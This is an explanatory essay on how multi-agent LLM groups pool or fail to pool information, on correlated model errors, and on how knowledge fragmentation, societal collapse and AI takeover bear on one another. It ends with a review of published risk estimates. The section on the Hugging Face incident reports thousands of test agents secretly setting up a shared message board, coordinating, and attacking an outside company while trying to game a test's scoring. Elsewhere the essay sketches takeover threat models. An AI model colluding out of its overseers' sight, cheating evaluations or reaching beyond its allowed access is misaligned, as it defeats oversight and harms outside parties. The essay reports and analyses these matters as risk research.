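*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts the task for AI. In one example, four agents must decide where people should go in an emergency. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels and that East Town has a shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the footpaths to it.

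The first agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts mean the bridge will flood. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck, so the tunnel is closed. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

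Li and colleagues gave three tasks like this to groups of people and to groups of agents running GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The table shows how often they chose correctly:

| | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

The agents reasoned better than people when they had every fact, but they gained less from discussion. It closed about half of the gap between the first and last rows for people, and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1. Human groups are not good at pooling knowledge either. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of earlier experiments, which found that people spend much more of a discussion on what everyone already knows than on what only one person knows.

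Li and colleagues then ran 65 tasks with 15 models. Groups with facts scattered among their members were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Discussion helped larger groups less. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tests of larger groups used only five tasks for each size.

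The agents could use the private facts once they had them. When every agent had to disclose all its facts in its first message, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent. A milder rule raised accuracy to 80 per cent without telling the agents that their facts differed. It required each agent to give one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the evidence before voting.

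These tasks exaggerate how often AI teams would fail in ordinary work, because the facts that all the agents share always favour the wrong answer. The agents also were not warned that the others might know something different, whereas engineers from different departments usually expect that. But adding a warning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original three tasks only from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent.

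### When one correct agent can persuade the rest

A group can also fail after one of its members has found the right answer. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out when a correct minority can win over a mistaken majority. In their model, each agent has a private answer and states a public one. If most of the others disagree with its private answer, it states the majority's answer instead with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a.

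An agent that speaks up may reconsider when others disagree with it. The net rate at which this moves agents towards the correct answer is γ. If almost everyone starts out wrong, the number of agents with the right private answer is multiplied in each round by

1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The term c·a is the share of correct agents lost because they go along with the majority, and (1 − c)·γ is the gain from dissent that the others can see. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger, which requires

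c < γ/(γ + a)

With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents hide their dissent less than 55 per cent of the time. With γ at 0.2 and a at 0.9, the limit falls to 18 per cent, so even a group whose agents voice their dissent 80 per cent of the time would stay wrong.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates from discussions among agents running nine different models. As the formula predicts, discussion helped less when agents hid their dissent more often relative to the limit. This pattern held on their own hidden-profile task and two other benchmarks but was unclear on a fourth. Agents hid their dissent less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value the group's cohesion.

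The "private answer" in these experiments is only what an AI agent says when asked separately and told that nobody will see its reply, so it may not reflect a stable view. The predictive model also leaves out the evidence. Real groups recovered more often than it predicted because an agent sometimes shared a useful clue that changed the others' answers.

### Conventions and committed minorities

For some decisions, such as which side of the road to drive on, a group only needs everyone to choose the same option. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how AI agents come to agree on such decisions. In most of their experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent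 could see the results of its last five meetings but wasn't told that it was part of a wider group.

All four models tested settled on a single letter, three of them within about fifteen rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Groups favoured some letters over others even when single agents showed no preference. In one experiment with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama-3.1 first chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third meeting the figure was 56.3 per cent, and it rose further in later meetings, a bias that a developer testing one agent at a time would have missed.

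The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the whole group's convention. Among AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was already using.

The later paper *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used four small models and words for emotions instead of letters. With one model, committed agents needed to make up only 3 per cent of the population to replace one word with another, but over 63 per cent to reverse the change. Some changes that no committed group could bring about directly became possible by way of a third word. But fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate word reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

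These results suggest that a few hijacked agents could change the working rules of a much larger group. They are weaker evidence about lock-in, because agents can switch letters without effort, whereas changing a railway gauge is expensive, and an agent that remembers only five meetings soon forgets the old convention. The experiments also don't show that a few stubborn agents could change what a group believes about something it can check.

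### Different models with the same mistakes

A team that uses models from several companies to catch one another's errors benefits less than it should, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, two models from different companies agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The companies had announced no link between them, but there may be one, so this case is a poor guide to models in general.

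*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When several models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If fifteen models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

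This could also have causes other than shared training. A well-written wrong option tempts many test-takers, including people who have never met. The vote also included models weaker than the best one, though a user facing a new subject would not know in advance which model to trust. Whatever the cause, counting how many models agree is a poor way to find out whether they are right.

It is less clear whether models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that they do and described this as a long-term threat to human creativity. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time gave answers that fell into just two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these answers with several methods and did not find two groups.

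Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the original paper had compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if different people wrote them. They also got more varied answers just by changing the instructions. They did not settle whether the hivemind exists. The evidence that models share mistakes on questions with known answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they give unusually similar answers to open-ended questions.

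### Beliefs that return as evidence

Models can also spread a mistake by repeating people's beliefs back to them, a loop described in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. The paper uses "lock-in" more narrowly than usual, to mean that confident false beliefs become entrenched in a whole population. Its mathematical model suggests a second cause, too much trust in the AI models' output.

A small example shows why trust matters. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident in a false belief, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A chatbot that learned the belief from people like them repeats it five times. If they treat each repetition as a new clue, as good as the evidence they started with, the odds become

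1.5 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 11.4 to 1

or about 92 per cent, although nobody has learned anything. Someone who realised where the chatbot's opinion came from would barely change their mind.

In the paper's simulations, the variety of beliefs shrank before the false ones became fixed. A loss of variety could therefore be an early warning, though variety also shrinks whenever people give up a mistake. The paper also reports a drop in variety in real conversations, but treats it as only partial support for its hypothesis.

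### How the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, pooled what they knew without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and return a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store.

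The fullest account of the Hugging Face incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three researchers wrote after six days at OpenAI. They counted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack to try to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that the company was testing under reduced safeguards.

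These agents shared information much more readily than the ones in hidden-profile tests. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Over the whole period, agents posted about twice as many messages offering information or ideas as messages asking for something. The agent that started the message board later met another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it a file of its findings so that the second agent could take over the research.

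The setting probably explains much of this difference. Agents stuck on impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for help, and they could see from the board that others had found things they had not. Some also had days to work, and newcomers could read earlier messages. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The laboratory experiments may therefore show a weakness in how researchers usually set up group discussions more than a fixed limit on what agents can do together.

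The agents divided the work through coordinators. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own task, because the results might help the other agents.

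The agents made up rules as they worked. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to wait, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding and the file disappeared, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored it. In another, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents also overwrote each other's work, and the main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

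New conventions spread much as they do in the letter game, though not always on the first attempt. One agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, set up its own, and by the next day the idea was spreading. After some agents posted under the wrong name, others began signing messages cryptographically. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

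METR's figures also show that the attack involved over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. Most of the roughly 500 agents that did not join were probably inactive at the time or had not yet arrived, so their absence is weak evidence that AI agents are reluctant to join a coalition.

The group's most wasteful mistake was a false belief about how the test worked. Within hours, agents had worked out how to find the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. According to METR, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to trick the check they expected.

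Agents passed this mistake on to newcomers as established fact. Many may also have made it independently, since nearly all of them ran the same model and could read the same paper. It was hard to correct because an agent could test the belief only by submitting its work, which ended its run. Some set up automatic alerts to report back after their runs ended, but several set off their own alerts by accident and had to tell the others to ignore them.

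Another mistake did not last as long. Some agents thought Hugging Face's computers might also run the programs they were supposed to break into. The coordinator assigned agents to look for a connection, and it seems to have dropped the idea after they found none. The agents could check this belief while they were still running, unlike their belief about the scoring.

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, some of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and METR warns that the model's account may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. METR thinks the group reached some goals that no agent could have reached alone, but found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking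 for.

### Which failures shrink as models improve

The models Li and colleagues tested reasoned well when given all the facts, with most of the best ones scoring above 80 per cent. They differed much more in how well they brought out private facts, and the better reasoners were not always better at this. Groups running Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 67 per cent after discussion, while versions of GPT-5 did little better than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-Mini.

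Those models are now more than a year old, but Mansuri and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments from August and September 2026. Models that reason at length before answering hid their dissent less often and used the evidence they were given better. However, they more often adopted the majority's answer privately, and they mostly shared evidence that supported their own choice. Turning off the reasoning made group discussion more useful.

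This failure looks fixable, because a simple rule about exchanging facts removed most of it in Li's experiments. Developers could build such a rule into their systems or train agents to follow it with current models. The agents on the message board shared information freely without a rule from their developers.

More capable models also seem better at agreeing on conventions in large groups. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that each model had a maximum group size above which its agents stopped reaching agreement. Some of the most capable models could agree in groups larger than people typically manage. This ability would help AI systems both to run a power grid together and to act together against people.

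Shared mistakes may be harder to get rid of. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when they were wrong. Suppose one model is wrong on 30 per cent of questions and a second repeats half of its mistakes. Both give the same wrong answer on 15 per cent of questions. If better models are wrong on only 10 per cent of questions but repeat 80 per cent of each other's mistakes, that figure falls to 8 per cent. People would get fewer wrong answers, but the second model would expose only a fifth of the first one's mistakes instead of half.

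Greater capability helps least with beliefs that a group cannot test until it is too late. A cleverer agent might have doubted that the ExploitGym scorer checked for cheating, but it would still have had to guess. AI systems planning to seize control would have the same problem, because they could not rehearse the whole attempt against real human defences. AI systems advising a government on restarting a national power grid would also have this problem if the grid had never completely failed before.

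## How each danger can cause or prevent the other

A government that has lost the engineers who could restart its power grid may have to let AI systems do the job. The country could collapse if the systems make a mistake, and if they have aims of their own, the government has given them control of its electricity. In this case lost know-how makes both catastrophes more likely, but a collapse could also prevent a takeover by destroying the industry that AI depends on.

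### Warnings that people cannot agree on

Knowledge fragmentation is a risk factor for AI takeover if it makes people worse at preventing one. The reference entry *Existential risk factor*, which cites Ord, uses the term "security factor" for the opposite, something that makes an existential catastrophe less probable.

Let f be the probability that a society's knowledge is badly fragmented when dangerous AI arrives. Let t₁ be the probability of takeover in that society, and t₀ the probability if its shared knowledge were in good order. Then

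P(takeover) = f·t₁ + (1 − f)·t₀

If f is the probability of fragmentation, and t₁ and t₀ are the probabilities of AI takeover with and without it, then fragmentation adds f·(t₁ − t₀) to the overall probability of takeover. For example, if f is 50 per cent, t₁ is 12 per cent and t₀ is 4 per cent, the probability of takeover is 8 per cent. Fragmentation accounts for half of that, even if it never causes a society to collapse by itself. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the difference between t₁ and t₀.

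To stop a takeover, someone has to notice the danger, others have to believe the warning, and enough of them have to act in time. Fragmentation makes people less likely to believe the warning. Suppose an employee leaks records of a company's AI model copying itself to outside servers, and the company calls them forgeries. The company's claim is plausible if anyone can produce convincing forgeries for a few cents each. At ten minutes per document, an expert would need about four working weeks to check a thousand.

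Even when experts check a fake quickly, the correction may reach people too late. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread online in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Specialists soon found signs of forgery, but Slovak law restricts campaign coverage in the last 48 hours before an election, which made it hard for newspapers and broadcasters to refute the recording before people voted. Nobody knows whether the recording changed the result.

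Governments may also be unable to tell whether a rival's research is meant to make AI safer or more powerful, because both kinds involve training and testing advanced models. Each government may then assume the worst and speed up its own work. Biological weapons present the same difficulty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, saying among other things that inspectors might expose trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they can track uranium and plutonium.

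AI falls somewhere between the two. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But counting chips would help much less once a developer published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because others could then run and modify the model themselves.

Fragmentation does not always help a takeover. Engineers can switch off a company's model without public agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 without waiting for it. An authoritarian government can keep to a treaty even if its citizens doubt the treaty's purpose. Widespread distrust could even make people harder for an AI system to win over. Public disagreement matters most when a shutdown would be expensive and would require many companies or countries to take part.

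### Epistemic disruption and "epistemic collapse"

AI progress can cause fragmentation. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine a century of intellectual progress happening between 1925 and 1935. They think AI could soon produce change at that speed, and they call its effect on how people reason and make decisions "epistemic disruption".

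They expect some of this effect to be harmful. People already spend perhaps $10 billion a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, so plenty of money is available to make AI persuasive. Some people may come to believe whatever the most skilful system tells them. Others may protect themselves by ignoring all arguments, including good ones. AI could also design ideologies to spread as widely as possible. Societies might fail to take important discoveries seriously because institutions are slow to change, some people benefit from outdated methods, or the public has learned to resist AI's arguments.

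But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the overall effect will probably be good. AI could check facts and arguments quickly, make forecasts that people can later compare with events, and advise governments on the likely results of a policy. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. They also assume that customers in a competitive market will prefer honest models.

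The blog post *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* argues that the danger of epistemic collapse, a systemic breakdown in how humanity decides what is true, is underestimated. Fact-checking works only if people agree on what counts as evidence, and people would not have time to learn whether to trust an AI forecaster if everything were changing at once. Users may also prefer comforting models to truthful ones. The post imagines a teacher in 2034 who is going through a divorce and gets a phone call offering advice, from a caller with her dead mother's exact voice and memories. The teacher also has no way to check the AI system that her sister uses to filter the news.

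In a note at the top of the post, the author calls much of its language overly dramatic and now has only 30 per cent confidence in the specific claims, but still 70 per cent in epistemic collapse during an intelligence explosion. In a March 2026 update, the author adds that society could probably avoid this collapse if it adopted new AI tools for collective reasoning, but considers that a big "if".

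The 70 per cent estimate is conditional on an intelligence explosion, and it is for a breakdown in how people form beliefs, which a society might survive. One reader of the post doubted that even this breakdown would happen. The reader argued that people hold strange beliefs about the age of the Earth because being wrong about it has no consequences for them, but they rarely make mistakes about which side of the road to drive on. This is a good reason to expect daily life to continue. It is less reassuring about takeover, because an ordinary person faces no consequences for being wrong about whether an AI company's safety tests are sound, so that kind of mistake could persist until it affected everyone.

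MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI may become able to disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use it to limit the disruption. Fragmentation would then be at its worst just as governments had to decide how to control much more powerful systems.

### What a collapse would do to AI

While it lasted, a global collapse would make an AI takeover very unlikely. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and those factories need equipment and materials from many countries. Data centres use enormous amounts of electricity, and their backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days. If power grids and world trade failed for years, developers could not train new models, and their existing chips would gradually wear out.

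Rodriguez and Jehn think people might rebuild an industrial society within a few thousand years after a collapse. If that happened, people would again have to learn how to control AI. Only a permanent collapse would rule out takeover for good, and that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

A partial collapse could make an AI takeover more likely. If some data centres kept running, a desperate government might give AI systems emergency powers with few checks. An AI system that planned to take over would have a reason to keep chip factories working until it could run them without people. It might even help prevent a collapse, which would make people trust it more.

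Hanson hopes that AI will arrive in time to prevent civilisation from declining. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* proposes letting markets shape AI cultures. This can work only if people build roughly human-level AI before the present civilisation falls, and it fails if fear leads them to make AI follow human culture. Many people who worry about takeover want AI to share human values, so in Hanson's view a safeguard against takeover could also stop AI from preventing decline.

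One reader replied that markets may be part of the problem, because companies push employees to put work before family and advertising encourages people to want goods that compete with having children. If that is right, markets, which Hanson relies on to reverse cultural decline, also contribute to the low birth rates he sees as its main symptom.

AI could also prevent a collapse in less speculative ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, partly through new weapons. But the same progress could provide defences, such as indoor lighting that kills germs and systems that detect new diseases early. They urge governments to develop these defences before the weapons arrive.

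### Losing control without a seizure of power

Some futures fit neither catastrophe well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, they say, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human labour and thought. If AI replaces people, the systems no longer need them, and votes and purchases lose much of their force too.

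People can buy coffee because employers need their work and pay them for it. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. A company that keeps its human staff after AI becomes cheaper and better will lose business to rivals that don't. People might not get a warning from their wages, because in one path Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every job.

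Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Beliefs that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves, so a harmful idea might now survive without healthy human believers. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

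States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A government funded by AI companies that used AI to run its police would have even less reason to listen. It could also predict protests and stop them before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another. Even if the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, the companies could use their wealth to influence the state, and citizens who lived on government payments would have little power over the government. The paper distinguishes two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford the land, energy and food they need, because AI-run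 businesses outbid them.

Ownership might protect some people, since shareholders would receive income from AI even if nobody had a job. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a warning, because it lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong starting position. But the entrepreneurs were people. If AI systems remained obedient, a few human owners might end up ruling everyone else. That would be terrible for most of humanity, but it would not be a loss of human control to AI.

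The claim that today's systems mostly serve people is also open to doubt. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with rich people or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Citizens often got what they wanted, but mainly because richer people wanted it too. If institutions already respond poorly to the public, people have less influence to lose than the argument assumes. People may also be worse at noticing and resisting the loss, which makes fragmented knowledge a risk factor for gradual disempowerment as well.

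Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios leave out resistance is strong for the early stages, when employers still need workers and governments still need votes, but weaker later, when a strike would no longer stop production. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people resist while employers and governments still need them.

Anyone comparing collapse with takeover has to decide where to count this outcome:

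| | Societal collapse | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Fast or slow | Slow |
| Institutions | Break down | May keep running | Keep running, with less human influence |
| Human consent | Not needed | AI acts against human wishes | People agree to many of the steps |
| Recovery | Often possible | Impossible by definition | Perhaps impossible |

It is best to count gradual disempowerment separately. If a comparison allows only two categories, gradual disempowerment belongs with takeover despite being slow, because in both cases people permanently lose control to AI while a complex civilisation continues. But if people hand their work over to AI, forget how to do it, and the AI systems then fail, that belongs with collapse, because the loss of know-how destroys the society.

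Whether gradual loss of control counts as takeover can change the ranking. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Someone who accepts anything close to that figure will rank takeover far above collapse if they count such a loss of control as takeover, but might rank collapse higher if they count only violent seizures of power.

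### Central control and separate regulators

Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against a sudden catastrophe from superintelligence with central control similar to the system that limits nuclear weapons, including international monitoring, strict rules for developers and plans for a joint emergency response. For harms that accumulate slowly, she wants many bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and separate monitoring of everything else.

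This division is sensible, but the central part carries risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a world government might use AI to stay in power for an extremely long time, since it would have no competitors. Better surveillance could catch someone preparing a biological attack or a coup, but it could also help a dictator find opponents. A central authority that used AI to control other AI would also be a tempting target, because whoever captured it would control the other AI too.

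Separate regulators avoid some of these dangers but may recreate fragmentation. If each one keeps its records to itself, they will be in the same position as the AI copies that each studied a single town's water pumps. They also need a rule for acting together. Suppose ten regulators each recognise a dangerous system 90 per cent of the time and wrongly condemn a safe one 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

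| Regulators needed to order a shutdown | Dangerous system stopped | Safe system stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | Almost never |
| Any one | Almost always | 40% |
| Any three | Almost always | 1% |

Requiring all ten regulators to agree usually leaves a dangerous system running, while letting any one of them act alone causes so many false alarms that people would soon ignore the alarms. The rule of three avoids both problems in this example. It would work much less well if all the regulators relied on the same AI model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

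### The cost of waiting

In an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals, and Ord says society should deal with it as fast as possible. A transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as the arrival of superintelligence, which he says society should manage with care. Slowing AI gives people more time to prepare for the transition but may prolong their exposure to other dangers.

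If global collapse has a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring each year, and safe, advanced AI would end that danger, delaying AI by ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of collapse. The delay then makes catastrophe less likely overall only if it cuts the chance of takeover by more than 2 points. But if only one collapse in ten would be permanent, the delay adds just 0.2 points to the chance of a collapse as severe as takeover, so a much smaller cut in the chance of takeover would justify it. If AI would not reduce the risk of collapse, delaying it does not add to that risk in this calculation.

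Hanson thinks waiting could do much more harm, because he expects innovation to slow as populations shrink. In his view, a delay of a few years would hardly matter, but a long one might mean that human-level AI never arrives.

The effect of slowing AI on shared knowledge depends on whether people restrict its development or its use. Pausing the training of the most advanced models would reduce the immediate danger of takeover, but people would keep using existing chatbots and might keep contributing less to public knowledge. Restricting chatbots in schools and workplaces could protect people's skills but wouldn't stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be temporary at best, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that refused them could become more powerful.

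### Measures that help with both

Common standards of evidence could reduce fragmentation, but if everyone relied on one source, its mistakes would spread. AI companies could likewise report their models' dangerous behaviour in a common format and let outsiders examine the records, while regulators used different AI models to study them. This would help people agree on what had happened without causing all the regulators to miss the same problem.

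Cameras can already attach a cryptographic signature to a picture, which helps people check where it came from without asking any authority to decide whether it is true. Similar signatures on an AI company's internal records would make a genuine leak harder to dismiss. A forger can still get a valid signature by using one of these cameras to photograph a fake picture on a screen, but signatures would make large-scale forgery slower and more expensive.

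Governments can also agree before a crisis on who will examine the evidence, how long they will have and who may order a shutdown. In Slovakia, such an agreement could have let officials respond to the fake recording during the 48 hours when newspapers and broadcasters were restricted. It would be just as useful in a blackout or after a report that an AI system had escaped its developer's control. However, rivals have to accept the procedure while they still trust one another enough to do so.

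Maintaining human skills may be the most useful measure. A city whose engineers can run the water supply by hand is less likely to break down after a cyberattack, and it can also switch off an AI system that behaves suspiciously, which a city without such engineers might have to leave running. Regular practice costs money, though, and looks wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong. Private operators that pay for it will have higher costs than those that don't, so the practice may survive only if the law requires it of every operator.

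## Estimates of the two probabilities

Researchers and forecasters have published many probabilities for disasters caused by AI, and a few for global catastrophes of any kind. None of the best-known surveys and forecasting tournaments included a question about the probability of collapse through fragmented knowledge. The nearest figures concern false information, and they cover outcomes much milder than collapse.

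### What AI researchers answered

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave different people different versions of the question:

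| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version comes closest to AI takeover. The first also covers gradual disempowerment and a terrorist who uses AI to make a deadly virus. Since losing control is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, the second probability should be no higher than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers.

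AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the first version had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when a fairly small share change their minds. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of researchers gave the outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave it at least 25 per cent.

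Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied. The survey probably also underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it draws on. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the 2023 round inflates the danger. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate the methods. The survey seems to be a fair record of what many AI researchers say when asked this question, but it doesn't show whether they can answer it accurately.

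Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the first question, and the median answer was about 50 per cent. People who attend an event on AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models, whose answers probably reflect the published surveys, so they add no independent evidence.

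### Forecasters and individual guesses

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together for four months in 2022. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. After months of argument, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert at 3 per cent.

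These figures leave out any takeover that people survive, so the superforecasters' and experts' probabilities for AI takeover could be a good deal higher than their estimates for extinction.

The institute has since begun regular surveys whose answers it can check against events. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. A Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr calls these surveys the best attempt to estimate the risk that its writer knows of. It concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the chance it will is worryingly high.

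In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates a one in ten chance that AI whose goals conflict with ours will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His total for all causes is one in six. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes this total as the chance of extinction and notes that it is 16 times the superforecasters' figure. But Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, so part of the difference comes from his broader definition.

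The estimate from the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, depends even more on a definition. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He defines doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if some people are still alive in some form. He expects competition to replace humans with beings that care about growth and little else. If he counted a lively future full of such beings as good, his estimate would be 5 to 10 per cent. Most of his estimate therefore depends on his judgement about which futures would be worth having. It also combines gradual disempowerment with sudden takeover, since he thinks the most likely future starts with gradual disempowerment and ends with a failure to control AI.

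Other individuals disagree just as widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Many of the AI experts surveyed knew little about the main arguments for AI risk, which may explain some of the disagreement, though LeCun has debated those arguments in public for years.

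In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which had less than half that time left. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

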